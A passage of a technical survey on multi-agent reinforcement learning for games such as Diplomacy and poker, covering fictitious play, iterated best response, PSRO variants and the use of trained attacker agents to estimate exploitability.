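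A slightly less accurate network scored 17.7 per cent against six copies of DipNet, an earlier network that imitates human players, while the more accurate one scored 13.3 per cent. The more accurate network sometimes ordered all its units to hold for many turns in a row, as happens in human games when a player leaves. Anthony and colleagues still chose the more accurate network, because every later iteration depends on accurate imitation and SBR easily corrects the repeated holds.

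### Iterated best response

In the IBR version, SBR responds to the latest policy network and uses the latest value network. It draws half of its candidates from the latest policy and half from the initial human-imitation policy. The new policy network represents only the latest response, so training requires only the latest and initial checkpoints, and playing requires only one.

No theorem guarantees that IBR converges in Diplomacy, even with exact responses. The proof for single-agent policy iteration fails because all seven players change their policies at once, and the proof for potential games requires a potential function and players who update one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) notes that exact IBR does converge in finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess. This result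 doesn't cover Diplomacy, which has seven players who move simultaneously. In the paper's experiments on poker, where players hide their cards, exact IBR did not converge.

### Learning an average with neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious play requires the average of all past responses, which a network can learn from examples. In neural fictitious self-play, Heinrich and Silver give each player two networks. One estimates the value of every action by Q-learning, and choosing the action with the highest value gives an approximate best response. The other learns the average of the player's past best responses by imitating them.

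The Q-learning network learns from a circular buffer, in which new experience overwrites the oldest. The averaging network needs examples from the whole run, so it uses a **reservoir buffer**. Once a buffer for $M$ moves is full, the program stores the $n$th move with probability $M/n$, overwriting a random old one. Every move so far is then equally likely to be in the buffer. For example, after 20 million moves, a buffer for 2 million contains each move with a probability of 10 per cent. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent moves in Leduc hold'em, training diverged.

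Players who learn at the same time also face a conflict over how to play. They should follow their average policies, because those are what the others need to respond to. But then they would produce no best-response moves for the averaging network to imitate. Heinrich and Silver's players therefore follow their best response in 10 per cent of games and their average policy in the rest, and put moves into the reservoir only from best-response games. Opponents thus train against

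$$\sigma=(1-\eta)\,\hat\pi+\eta\,\hat\beta,\qquad \eta=0.1,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the average policy and $\hat\beta$ the latest best response. This mixture is a forecast of where the average is heading. With η = 0.5, progress stalled.

Learning an average policy is not enough if no player uses it during training. Heinrich and Silver also tested players who always followed their Q-learning networks while a separate network passively learned their average policy. Neither the latest policies nor the average approached equilibrium. They attribute the failure to the training data, which covered a narrow range of situations and changed abruptly, whereas an average policy changes slowly.

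In Leduc hold'em, neural fictitious self-play came about as close to equilibrium as fictitious play that visits every state does after about 1,000 iterations. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, it lost 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the three best programs from a 2014 competition, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who folds every hand.

Averaging may not be worth the trouble in adversarial games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 7,000 training runs and measured exact exploitability in five large adversarial games. Methods based on fictitious play did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, so policy gradient methods are worth trying before neural fictitious self-play in such games. The comparison does not cover mixed-motive games like Diplomacy.

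### FPPI-1

Like neural fictitious self-play, FPPI-1 trains one policy network on the average of all past responses, but it gets the responses from SBR instead of a Q-learning network, which has to assign a value to every action. In Diplomacy this would be possible only if the program split a turn into smaller choices, such as one order at a time. The latest policy network in FPPI-1 represents the average, so SBR responds to that network.

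To produce training data, the program picks a random past iteration before each game and recreates that iteration's response from the checkpoints SBR used at the time. By iteration 20, only one game in 20 uses the newest response, so the network keeps learning from old and possibly weak responses. This also weakens the next response, because SBR depends on the quality of its candidates and values. The program must store all the old checkpoints during training, although a reservoir buffer could have a similar effect. After training, only one network is needed to play the average policy.

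That network predicts each player's orders separately, which loses the correlation between players. If France moved to Belgium only in those past iterations in which England supported the move, the network may still produce one order without the other. (The network also sees the orders from the previous movement turn, which may contain hints about which iteration it is imitating.)

The theorem that continuous-time FP approaches the set of CCEs requires responses to the joint average, but FPPI-1 responds to a product of separate averages.

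### FPPI-2

In FPPI-2, the policy network learns only the latest response, and the saved checkpoints together represent the average policy. The program samples an opponent profile by picking one past checkpoint at random and drawing every player's orders from it. An English order supporting a French move therefore comes from the same checkpoint as the move, which preserves the correlation between the two players' orders. SBR can also use the newest candidate moves and value estimates, whichever checkpoint supplies the opponents' orders.

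FPPI-2 thus responds to the joint average, as the theorem requires, but departs from it in other ways:

- **Later turns.** The opponents' orders come from a past checkpoint for one turn only. The latest value network then scores the resulting position, and it has learned from games in which everyone plays the latest response.
- **Weights.** FP over complete plans gives a past policy more weight in positions that it often reaches. FPPI-2 gives all checkpoints equal weight in every position, including positions that some of them would never reach.
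- **The tested policy.** The theorem is about the record of all past play, but Anthony and colleagues tested the final network, which represents only the latest response.

Both FPPI versions also replace continuous time with a small number of separate iterations, and exact responses with SBR. Some error in the responses may be tolerable. When Heinrich and Silver added random errors to the best responses in exact FP on poker, more frequent errors gave worse results, but the results still improved over time. However, that game was two-player zero-sum, and random errors are less harmful than a value network that always overrates the same positions.

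For testing, Anthony and colleagues ran the final networks of all three versions at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent for two orders, for example, become 98 and 2 per cent. Even the FPPI-1 agent therefore did not play the average that its network had learned.

### Storage and the cost of playing

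| | IBR | FPPI-1 | FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network learns | Latest response | Average of all responses | Latest response |
| SBR responds to | Latest network | Latest network, which represents the average | Randomly chosen past checkpoints |
| Checkpoints needed for training | Latest and initial | All, to recreate old responses | All, to supply opponents |
| Checkpoints needed for playing | One | One | One for the latest response, all for the average |

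Playing a turn takes only one network, even for the FPPI-2 average, because a player draws one checkpoint before the game and uses it until the end. The average requires extra storage for the checkpoints. To reproduce the joint average, all seven players must also use the same draw, and someone who controls only one player cannot ensure this.

A single network can store many policies if it receives the iteration number as an input. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2023), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, trained 11 policies this way in two-player zero-sum video games. The program draws one earlier policy as the opponent for each whole game. The value network receives the opponent's number, which can make its estimates less noisy, but the policy must not, because it would then learn a separate reply to each opponent instead of one best response to their average. Cloud and colleagues do not expect this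 design to work for more than 100 policies. Each run took about five days.

A variant of fictitious play trains each policy only against every second earlier policy and the most recent one. In a simple fighting game where the largest possible reward was 20, this variant improved the worst-case payoff from −10.6 to −7.4. In a second game, it performed almost identically to standard fictitious play.

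### Comparing opponents, values and candidates

Anthony and colleagues trained agents with 15 combinations of opponents, value networks and candidate sources. They tested each agent in games against six opponents drawn at random from the final agents of all 15 combinations. The table shows each agent's average score in per cent, where an equal share would be 14.3.

| Source of candidates | Latest opponents, latest values | Past opponents, latest values | Past opponents, past values | Mean |
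|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (human imitation) | 9.6 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Random past checkpoint | 15.4 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| Half past, half initial | 14.3 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Latest | 16.0 | 17.4 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Half latest, half initial | 16.4 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Mean | 14.3 | 14.5 | 9.9 | |

The agents in the left column use IBR and those in the middle column use FPPI-2. In the right column, the top three use FPPI-1 and the other two use FPPI-2. The scores are accurate to about half a percentage point, but this margin reflects only the number of test games. Scores from another training run with the same settings could differ by more.

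On average, responding to past opponents instead of the latest ones raised the score by only 0.2 points. Using past value networks as well lowered it by 4.6 points. The past value network came from the same checkpoint as the opponents, so it should have been better suited to predicting how they would continue, but evidently this did not make up for it being less well trained.

The FPPI-1 agents may have scored poorly partly because their policy networks also learned an average that included old responses. The two FPPI-2 agents in the right column are a cleaner comparison because they differ from the agents beside them in the middle column only in their values. Using past values lowered their scores from 17.4 to 9.7 and from 17.6 to 12.5.

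Averaging the opponents helped when the candidates were good. It added 1.4 points with the latest candidates and 1.2 when half of them came from the initial policy. With candidates from a random past checkpoint, it lowered the score by 1.4 points, although in Blotto those candidates had worked best against past opponents. Good orders are much rarer in Diplomacy, so using an older source of candidates probably does more harm there.

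Sampling candidates only from the initial human-imitation policy gave the worst results, because improvements cannot build on one another. Suppose the best order has a probability of 1 per cent in the initial policy, and SBR chooses it whenever it is among the 16 candidates. If all candidates keep coming from the initial policy, SBR finds this order 15 per cent of the time in every iteration. If they come from the latest policy, the network learns to play the order 15 per cent of the time, so SBR finds it 92 per cent of the time in the next iteration. With eight candidates from each policy, SBR finds it 75 per cent of the time in the next iteration. The candidates from the initial policy also give SBR a chance to recover an order that the latest policy has wrongly stopped playing.

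The ranking changed when the six opponents were copies of DipNet. Agents trained only with human-imitation candidates averaged 25.5 per cent, those with half latest and half initial candidates 21.4, and those with only the latest candidates 13.7. Anthony and colleagues suggest that human candidates keep an agent's style closer to DipNet's, which helps it play among copies of DipNet. Using past values again did no harm, averaging 23.1 per cent, against 21.1 for past opponents with the latest values. Testing against DipNet alone would therefore have favoured the settings that did worst against the stronger agents.

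Human candidates also have a drawback. When six copies of an FPPI-2 agent trained only with the latest candidates played against one agent from the pool, the outsider scored 6.9 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent when half of the training candidates came from the initial policy. The mixture is still the best compromise in these experiments because it gave the highest scores against the pool and kept most of the advantage against DipNet.

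### Other ways to train the two networks

BRPI's value network learns from final results, so every position in a game has the same target for a given player, even if a mistake much later decided the outcome. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* instead computes an approximate equilibrium of the current turn, using the value network to score the positions that could follow. The expected value of this equilibrium becomes the target:

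$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V(s)+\alpha\Big[r(s)+\gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here α is the learning rate, σ the equilibrium's distribution over joint actions, and $f(s,a)$ the next position. The target does not depend on how the rest of the game turns out, so players can make random exploratory moves without distorting it. But any error in the value of the next position carries over into the target. The policy network learns the equilibrium's probabilities and proposes candidate actions for the next search. With exact values and tables instead of networks, this method converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it has no such guarantee for seven-player Diplomacy.

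The policy network can stay fixed during training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) includes a variant that always draws candidate orders from the human-imitation network and updates only the value network. This avoids training a new policy in each iteration, but the agent must search on every turn to benefit from the better values, and it can choose only among orders that the imitation network proposes.

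## Keeping a population of policies and solving the game between them

FPPI-2 weights every saved checkpoint equally, so a weak early policy counts as much as a strong recent one. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced **Policy-Space Response Oracles** (PSRO), which also keeps every policy but sets their weights based on how they perform against each other.

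### The PSRO loop

Each player starts with one stored policy, usually random play. Every round then has four steps:

1. Play games between the stored policies and record each player's average reward for every combination. This payoff table defines a meta-game, in which each player chooses which stored policy to send in.
2. Use a **meta-solver** to turn the table into a probability distribution over each player's stored policies.
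3. For each player, train a best response to opponents who draw a policy from these distributions at the start of every game. The response can be any policy in the full game.
4. Add the new policies to the store.

The meta-solver determines which procedure results. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives IBR, and weighting all policies equally gives FP. Using a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game gives **double oracle**, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003 for two-player games.

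In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. The game is symmetric, so both players can share one population of policies, which here starts with rock.

| Meta-solver | Weights in round 1 | Adds | Weights in round 2 | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest policy only (IBR) | Rock 1 | Paper | Paper 1 | Scissors |
| Equal weights (FP) | Rock 1 | Paper | Rock ½, paper ½ | Paper |
| Nash equilibrium (double oracle) | Rock 1 | Paper | Paper 1 | Scissors |

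In round 2 the payoff table covers rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so both players choose paper at the meta-game's equilibrium, and the best response is scissors. FP instead responds to an equal mix of rock and paper. Against that mix, paper earns ½ on average, scissors 0 and rock −½, so FP adds a second copy of paper.

In round 3, IBR responds to scissors with rock and keeps cycling. Double oracle has all three actions, and its equilibrium weights each 1/3. No response earns more than 0 against this mixture, so the program can stop. FP approaches the same mixture slowly, and only if the program keeps duplicates. If it discarded the second copy of paper, rock and paper would keep equal weights and the best response would always be paper.

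Double oracle ends at a Nash equilibrium in every finite game, provided the program finds exact equilibria of the meta-games and exact best responses. The weights are already an equilibrium among the stored policies, so any policy that earns more must be new. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the program eventually finds no new policy that earns more, and the weights are then an equilibrium of the full game.

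This argument does not require a zero-sum game. In Shapley's game, where FP cycles forever, double oracle adds one number per round if both players start on 1. After four rounds it has stored all three numbers for both players, so the meta-game is the full game and its equilibrium is the right one, but the method has saved no work. The same happens in rock-paper-scissors. Double oracle is useful in large games only if a small share of the policies can form an equilibrium.

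Lanctot and colleagues trained the responses with reinforcement learning and compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play in two- and three-player Leduc hold'em. PSRO improved faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play eventually came closer to equilibrium. They suggest this is because neural fictitious self-play learns an average at every decision point, while PSRO only mixes complete policies.

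An equilibrium can also give most stored policies no weight, and a response trained against the few that remain may do badly against anything else. Lanctot and colleagues therefore spread a fixed share of the probability evenly over all stored policies. In Leduc hold'em, a share of 40 per cent gave the lowest NashConv.

A population can also make policies less dependent on the partner they trained with. In a two-player game of laser tag, independent learners from the same training run scored a combined 30.4 points on a small map. When Lanctot and colleagues paired learners from different runs, the total fell by 34 per cent on that map and by 72 per cent on the largest map. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were only 5.5 and 15 per cent, although PSRO players from the same run scored about 7 per cent less on these two maps than independent learners from the same run.

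### What breaks with many players or mixed motives

With $K$ stored policies for each of $n$ players, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries, one for each combination of policies. Twenty policies for each of the seven powers in Diplomacy would give 1.28 billion entries, and one more policy per power would add another 521 million. Each entry also takes many games to estimate accurately.

The parallel version of PSRO avoids the table. It fixes the number of policies in advance, trains them all at once, and updates their weights from sampled games. Storage then grows only as $n^2K^2$. However, every process trains against slightly outdated copies of the other policies, so the result only approximates PSRO.

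**The meta-solver.** Finding a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game is PPAD-complete unless the game has a special structure, such as being two-player zero-sum. The meta-game may also have several equilibria. The crossroads game described earlier, where two drivers can each go or wait, has three. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each goes with probability 1/11, so both wait 83 per cent of the time and each earns 0 on average. Double oracle can stop at any of the three.

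**Correlation.** In each of these equilibria, at least one driver does worse than with the traffic light. A Nash meta-solver cannot reproduce the traffic light because it gives each player separate weights, and better weights or longer training cannot fix this.

### α-Rank

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei et al., 2019) replaces the Nash equilibrium with **α-Rank**, which uses a graph with one point for every combination of stored policies. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can gain by making that switch. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of going backwards. α-Rank weights each combination by how often the walk visits it in the long run.

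These weights are unique, and a program can compute them by solving a system of linear equations, even in games with many players. Almost all the weight goes to **sink components**, groups of combinations that arrows lead into but not out of. Shapley's game has one sink component, the six cells through which fictitious play cycles. Each cell gets a weight of about 1/6, so both players earn about ½ on average, which is more than they earn at the Nash equilibrium. But one player could gain by switching in each of these cells, so α-Rank describes where a sequence of such switches leads rather than a state in which nobody could gain by switching.

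Ordinary best responses may never find a sink component. Muller and colleagues construct a game in which policy X beats all four others by a tiny margin, while the others beat each other by much larger ones. X is the only sink component, but the program keeps choosing policies with large wins and stops after storing the other four. A **preference-based best response** fixes this by counting how often a new policy earns more than the stored one, regardless of the margin, so X gets the highest possible score.

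With exact preference-based responses, the guarantees are as follows:

- In a two-player symmetric game, the program stops with at least a cycle from the game's only sink component in its store.
- In other games, it may stop without finding any sink component. If each response has to be a new policy that improves on at least one weighted combination, the program finds at least one complete sink component.

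Neither result guarantees a Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Preference-based responses are also harder to train, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward rather than the preference-based objective. The two objectives are equivalent in some games, including two-player symmetric games in which every result is a win or a loss.

Muller and colleagues tested both kinds of response on random general-sum games with up to five players and 30 actions each, which gives up to about 24 million joint actions. Preference-based responses consistently found more of the α-Rank combinations. They also tested α-Rank weights with ordinary best responses in poker with up to five players. In three-player Leduc hold'em, NashConv fell fastest with α-Rank weights, and equal weights came second for most of the run. These poker games are zero-sum, even with more than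 two players.

### Joint PSRO

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, keep the correlation by giving weights to combinations of policies. In their **Joint PSRO**, the meta-solver finds a CCE of the meta-game, and each player then trains a best response to the others' joint distribution:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i\in\arg\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{\pi_{-i}}\sigma(\pi_{-i})\,r_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

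Here $\sigma(\pi_{-i})$ is the probability that the other players use the combination $\pi_{-i}$. If an English policy supports a French one, the meta-solver can make them appear together. At the crossroads, it can choose the traffic light once both drivers' stores contain "go" and "wait".

Joint PSRO converges to a CCE in every finite game, with any number of players, if the best responses are exact. The proof is the same as for double oracle. As long as the weights are not a CCE of the full game, some player has a best response that is not yet in the population, and there are only finitely many policies to add. Convergence can take exponential time. A linear program finds a CCE in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

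To save computation, a program can train a response for only one player per round, but the meta-solver must then return the same weights whenever the store is unchanged. Suppose a two-player meta-game has two CCEs, and that with a policy outside the store, only player 1 can improve on the first and only player 2 can improve on the second. If the meta-solver returns the second whenever player 1 is being trained and the first whenever player 2 is, the program never adds a policy, even though neither is a CCE of the full game.

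A second version of Joint PSRO converges to a correlated equilibrium. It trains a separate response for each policy that the meta-solver might assign to a player, so each player's population can double every round and exceed a thousand policies after ten rounds. Marris and colleagues added only the most profitable of these responses for each player in their experiments.

They tested both versions with exact best responses on three games. In three-player Kuhn poker, a small zero-sum game, several meta-solvers reached a CCE to within numerical accuracy. The other two games have two players and are not zero-sum:

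- **Trade Comm.** Each player receives one of three items, sends the other a message, and then proposes a trade. Both earn 1 if the trades are compatible. Equal weights and an approximate Nash meta-solver made no progress, while all the exact CCE meta-solvers found the best solution.
- **Sheriff.** A smuggler tries to bring in contraband, and a sheriff can inspect the cargo or take a bribe. The best CCE by total reward gives the smuggler 13.64 and the sheriff 2. The best correlated equilibrium gives them only 0.82 and 0, because it also has to remain attractive after players learn which policy they have been assigned. Joint PSRO found both solutions, though not with every meta-solver.

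These high rewards depended partly on how the program broke ties. It always chose the first of several equally good actions, which gave players a shared convention without their having to learn one. In Trade Comm, for example, all messages are equally good for a player whose partner ignores them. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments with random tie-breaking. Joint PSRO still approached a CCE in both games, but not the one with the highest total reward.

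### One network for all the policies

Training a separate network for every policy means relearning basic skills, such as walking or seeing, each time. Liu and colleagues instead store all policies in one network. The network takes a list of numbers as an input, and this list determines which policy it plays.

Updating one policy can change the others by accident. Suppose player 1 always announces "left", and player 2 learns to respond. Player 2 gets no practice in responding to "right", so later training can change how its policy responds to that announcement. A new policy for player 1 that announces "right" would then face an opponent whose response keeps changing.

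To prevent this, the program freezes a copy of the network at the start of each round and trains the new responses against it. It then trains the shared network to reproduce both the new responses and the frozen copy's old policies. If the network reproduces both exactly, the method is equivalent to Joint PSRO and converges to a CCE under the same conditions. In practice, the copying is approximate. A second network predicts the entries of the payoff table, so the program does not have to play games for every combination of policies.

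Liu and colleagues tested this method on six small games, including three-player Kuhn poker, Trade Comm and Sheriff. With up to 64 policies per player, it approached a CCE in all six about as fast as exact Joint PSRO. In a cooperative control task, one player moved the front legs of a simulated cheetah and the other its rear legs. The cheetah ended up running faster on average with the 16 policies learned in sequence than with pairs trained by self-play.

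The largest test was a four-player game of capture the flag, in which two teams of two navigated with a limited view. The method learned eight policies. To check for a CCE, Liu and colleagues trained six separate agents to exploit the weights from each round. From the sixth round on, none of these agents earned more than the equilibrium policies.

Agents trained from scratch stopped finding improvements after the third round, while agents that started with the shared network's vision and memory still found some in rounds four and five. A failure to find a better response may therefore only mean that the learner lacks basic skills. PSRO's stopping rule has the same problem whenever the responses are learned.

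### Teams that compete with each other

In a CCE or Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone, but teammates may gain by changing their policies together. This example is adapted from *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Suppose two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors. Each member picks 0 or 1. The team plays rock if both pick 0, scissors if both pick 1, and paper if they differ.

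If everyone picks 1, both teams play scissors. This is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone turns the team's scissors into paper, which loses. But if both teammates switch, they play rock and win. At a **team equilibrium**, where no team can gain even by changing all its members' policies, each team plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. Teammates can't do this by randomising independently. For rock and scissors to be equally likely, their probabilities of picking 0 must add up to 1, so the chance that both pick 0 is at most ¼, below the ⅓ required. They need to draw a joint policy, which they can do from a store of team policies.

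Double oracle finds a team equilibrium if it treats each team as one player and finds exact team best responses. In the team rock-paper-scissors experiment of Xu and colleagues, self-play and fictitious self-play got stuck on scissors, as did PSRO when each new policy started from the previous one. Training each new PSRO policy from scratch avoided this but was slow.

Fictitious Cross-Play combines the two. A main policy trains throughout, playing against itself in 20 per cent of games and against stored policies in the rest. Counter-policies, which start from scratch or from an early checkpoint, learn to beat past versions of the main policy. They then join the stored policies and help push the main policy out of equilibria that a team can exploit.

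The main numerical comparison used a battle game with three agents on each side. Xu and colleagues estimated team exploitability by training new teams to beat each result, so the true exploitability may be higher. A higher Elo rating means better results in games between the methods.

| Method | Estimated team exploitability | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 | 1627 |
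| PSRO, equal weights | 24.63 | 1495 |
| PSRO, Nash equilibrium | 22.54 | 1544 |
| Fictitious Cross-Play | 10.62 | 1832 |

In simulated football with 11 players per side, Fictitious Cross-Play won over 94 per cent of its games against the hardest built-in opponent and against an agent trained partly by imitation. Xu and colleagues prove that many self-play methods can miss the team equilibrium, and that this equilibrium is easier to find against a fixed opponent. They do not prove that Fictitious Cross-Play converges. All the games are zero-sum between two fixed teams, so these results provide little evidence about Diplomacy, where players choose whom to cooperate with and can change their minds every turn.

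### Two methods from 2026

Two recent variants change how PSRO obtains its best responses. In the first, Bighashdel and colleagues train all players' responses on one shared set of games, which halved the number of training games in Leduc hold'em. They also tested this method on three simulated movement games, including a chase with one runner and two pursuers. When exploration was aimed at the responses still in training, the method came about as close to equilibrium as ordinary PSRO, and both did better than agents that learned independently. It did worse than PSRO without that exploration. Some of these games have three agents, grouped into two opposing sides.

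The second method replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes policies as code. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model the rules of the game and the code, or a summary, of the opponents that have weight in the meta-game. The model writes a program to beat them and can then revise it up to ten times based on its score. Alternatively, an evolutionary search called AlphaEvolve can produce and test many variations. The resulting policies are easier for people to read than a neural network.

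Hennes and colleagues ran this for 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. Random play is an equilibrium in this game, but it cannot exploit an opponent's habits. They evaluated the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs, many from past competitions.

| Method | Average score per match | Largest average loss to any program |
|---|---|---|
| Code, written once | 130.2 | 66.7 |
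| Code, revised using its score | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Regret minimisation through self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 |

Every version that used code did far better than PSRO with neural networks, but an older method based on regret minimisation beat them all on both measures. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, so newer models may do better. The evolutionary search won less on average because the meta-game gives little weight to weak opponents, so the search gained little by learning to exploit them.

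The other test game was repeated Leduc hold'em. Hennes and colleagues expect the method to extend to general games, but both test games are two-player, symmetric and zero-sum. With more players, the method would still need a payoff table and a meta-solver, and the prompt would have to describe combinations of opponents.

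## Measuring how close training came to equilibrium

Each of these training loops returns policies whether or not they are close to an equilibrium. A program can calculate the distance exactly in a small game, but in Diplomacy it can only search for profitable deviations. If the search finds none, it may have been too weak to find one.

### Exact calculation in small games

NashConv is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, so computing it exactly requires an exact best response for every player. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the calculation for agents trained on two-player games with hidden information. The program first records the network's action probabilities in a complete table covering every situation a player can tell apart. It then works through the full game tree to find the best response, weighting every chance event by its true probability. The only remaining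 approximation is the network's numerical output.

The result would be meaningless if the best response were computed in the wrong game or used hidden information. *NashDreamer* agents learn partly from a model of the game, so the best response to them has to be computed in the true game. If a program represents simultaneous moves as one player moving after the other, the later player must not know the earlier move. In rock-paper-scissors, a best responder who could see the opponent's throw would win every time, and NashConv would be 2 at the equilibrium instead of 0.

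Distance to a CCE needs one extra precaution. Anthony and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CCEDist}(\mu)=\sum_{i}\max\Big(0,\;\max_{a_i'}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[r_i(a_i',a_{-i})-r_i(a)\big]\Big).$$

Without the zero, one player's loss from deviating could cancel another's gain. A player may lose by deviating from a correlated arrangement. For example, drivers who obey the traffic light earn ½ on average, while the best fixed action earns 0, so their gain from deviating is −½. NashConv does not need the zero because a player can always keep their current policy, so the largest gain is never negative.

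Papers also use the word "exploitability" for different quantities. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) average the players' gains, while *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the maximum. The possible difference grows with the number of players. If the average gain among seven players is 0.05, one of them may be able to gain 0.35 and the others nothing, so the policies may form only a 0.35-Nash equilibrium.

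Exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as games get larger. Timbers and colleagues call it barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit version has about $10^{160}$.

### One newcomer against six copies

In Diplomacy, the usual test places one attacker in a randomly chosen country against six copies of a policy π. If all seven players used π, their average score would be 1/7, or 14.3 per cent. An attacker who averages more than that has found a profitable deviation in at least one country, so seven copies of π are not at a Nash equilibrium.

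With a perfect attacker, this test would measure NashConv. Let $u_i$ be the highest score that a player of country $i$ can achieve against six copies of π. The scores of seven copies add up to 1, so

$$\text{exploitability}=\frac17\sum_{i=1}^{7}u_i-\frac17=\frac{\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi)}{7}.$$

An attacker who always won would have a margin of 6/7, which corresponds to a NashConv of 6.

A match between one agent and six copies of another tests only the policy used by the six, so reversing the numbers changes which policy is tested. Suppose seven drivers all keep left. A driver who moves to the right alone gets stuck, so keeping left is an equilibrium. If six drivers move to the right together, the one who still keeps left gets stuck. This shows that keeping left is not a profitable deviation when everyone else keeps right, but it doesn't show whether keeping left was an equilibrium, because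 six players changed their policies at once.

### What an attacker can prove

No attacker can outscore a true best response, so an attacker's margin is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error in the test games. A stronger attacker gives a tighter bound. In small poker and dice games where the exact NashConv is known, the attackers trained by Timbers and colleagues achieved between 86 and 99.6 per cent of it.

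*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* shows how much an agent's measured weakness can depend on the choice of attacker in a larger game. Its agent for a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, beat leading human players. An attacker trained with a standard reinforcement learning method won 77.0 per cent of its games against this agent. Another attacker, which started from the agent's own networks and continued training with a modified version of the agent's method, won 90.5 per cent. This second attacker won 65.7 per cent when only its value network was trained.

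Using several different attackers reduces this risk. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers, with different methods and starting points, against $N-1$ copies of a policy and reports the best attacker's margin as a lower bound. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so it is safer to measure that attacker again on fresh games. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new attacker from scratch for 10,000 updates at every checkpoint it evaluates. This fixed budget makes checkpoints easier to compare, but a falling margin may mean only that the policy has become harder to attack within that budget.

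The margin doesn't measure how hard the weakness was to find. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs. Their attacker learned to beat an AlphaZero-style Go program even when the program searched more before each move, but learning to do so took much longer.

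That attack worked partly because the scoring software did not remove dead stones. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, and the program then passed, with a high estimate of its chance of winning. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the program. Reading some of the games behind a large margin is therefore worthwhile.

### Attacks on the Diplomacy agents

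Anthony and colleagues attacked their agents with SBR, which draws opponent profiles from the policy under attack. Their few-shot attack takes candidate orders from the human-imitation network and values from an unrelated training run. They limited it to one, two or four profiles per turn because people can learn to exploit older Diplomacy programs within a few games. The strongest attack they found on the trained agents takes candidates from both the imitation network and the target, and uses the target's value network. Both attacks consider 64 candidates at each of four temperatures.

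The table shows the attacker's margin over an equal share, in percentage points, as reported in the conference version of the paper. Each network plays at the temperature that gave the highest lower bound. The "SBR on" rows show attacks on the SBR policies that the final networks would next learn to imitate.

| Policy under attack | Few-shot, 1 profile | 2 | 4 | Strongest, 1 profile | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
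| Human imitation | 17.0 | 21.6 | 26.1 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 26.1 |
| IBR | 4.5 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
| FPPI-1 | 5.7 | 13.0 | 18.2 | 12.9 | 20.1 | 27.5 |
| FPPI-2 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 21.8 | 26.6 |
| SBR on IBR | 0.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 19.3 |
| SBR on FPPI-1 | −1.8 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| SBR on FPPI-2 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 15.1 | 23.0 |

All the agents are far from equilibrium. A margin of 32.5 points means one attacker averaged nearly 47 per cent against six copies of the IBR agent, more than three times an equal share. NashConv is therefore at least about 2.3, out of a maximum of 6. The true value is probably much higher, because the margins were still rising steeply between two and four profiles, and SBR optimises only one turn at a time.

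Few-shot attacks worked less well on the trained agents than on the imitation network, and their margins fell during training, while the strongest attack stayed about as effective. The difference may arise because the few-shot attack always draws its candidates from human play, which may suit a network less as its style becomes less human.

The imitation network has the same figures in both halves of the table because its value network was too inaccurate for the stronger kind of attack. The attackers were better adapted to the trained agents than to the imitation network, so the right-hand columns do not show that training made the agents more exploitable than the network they started from.

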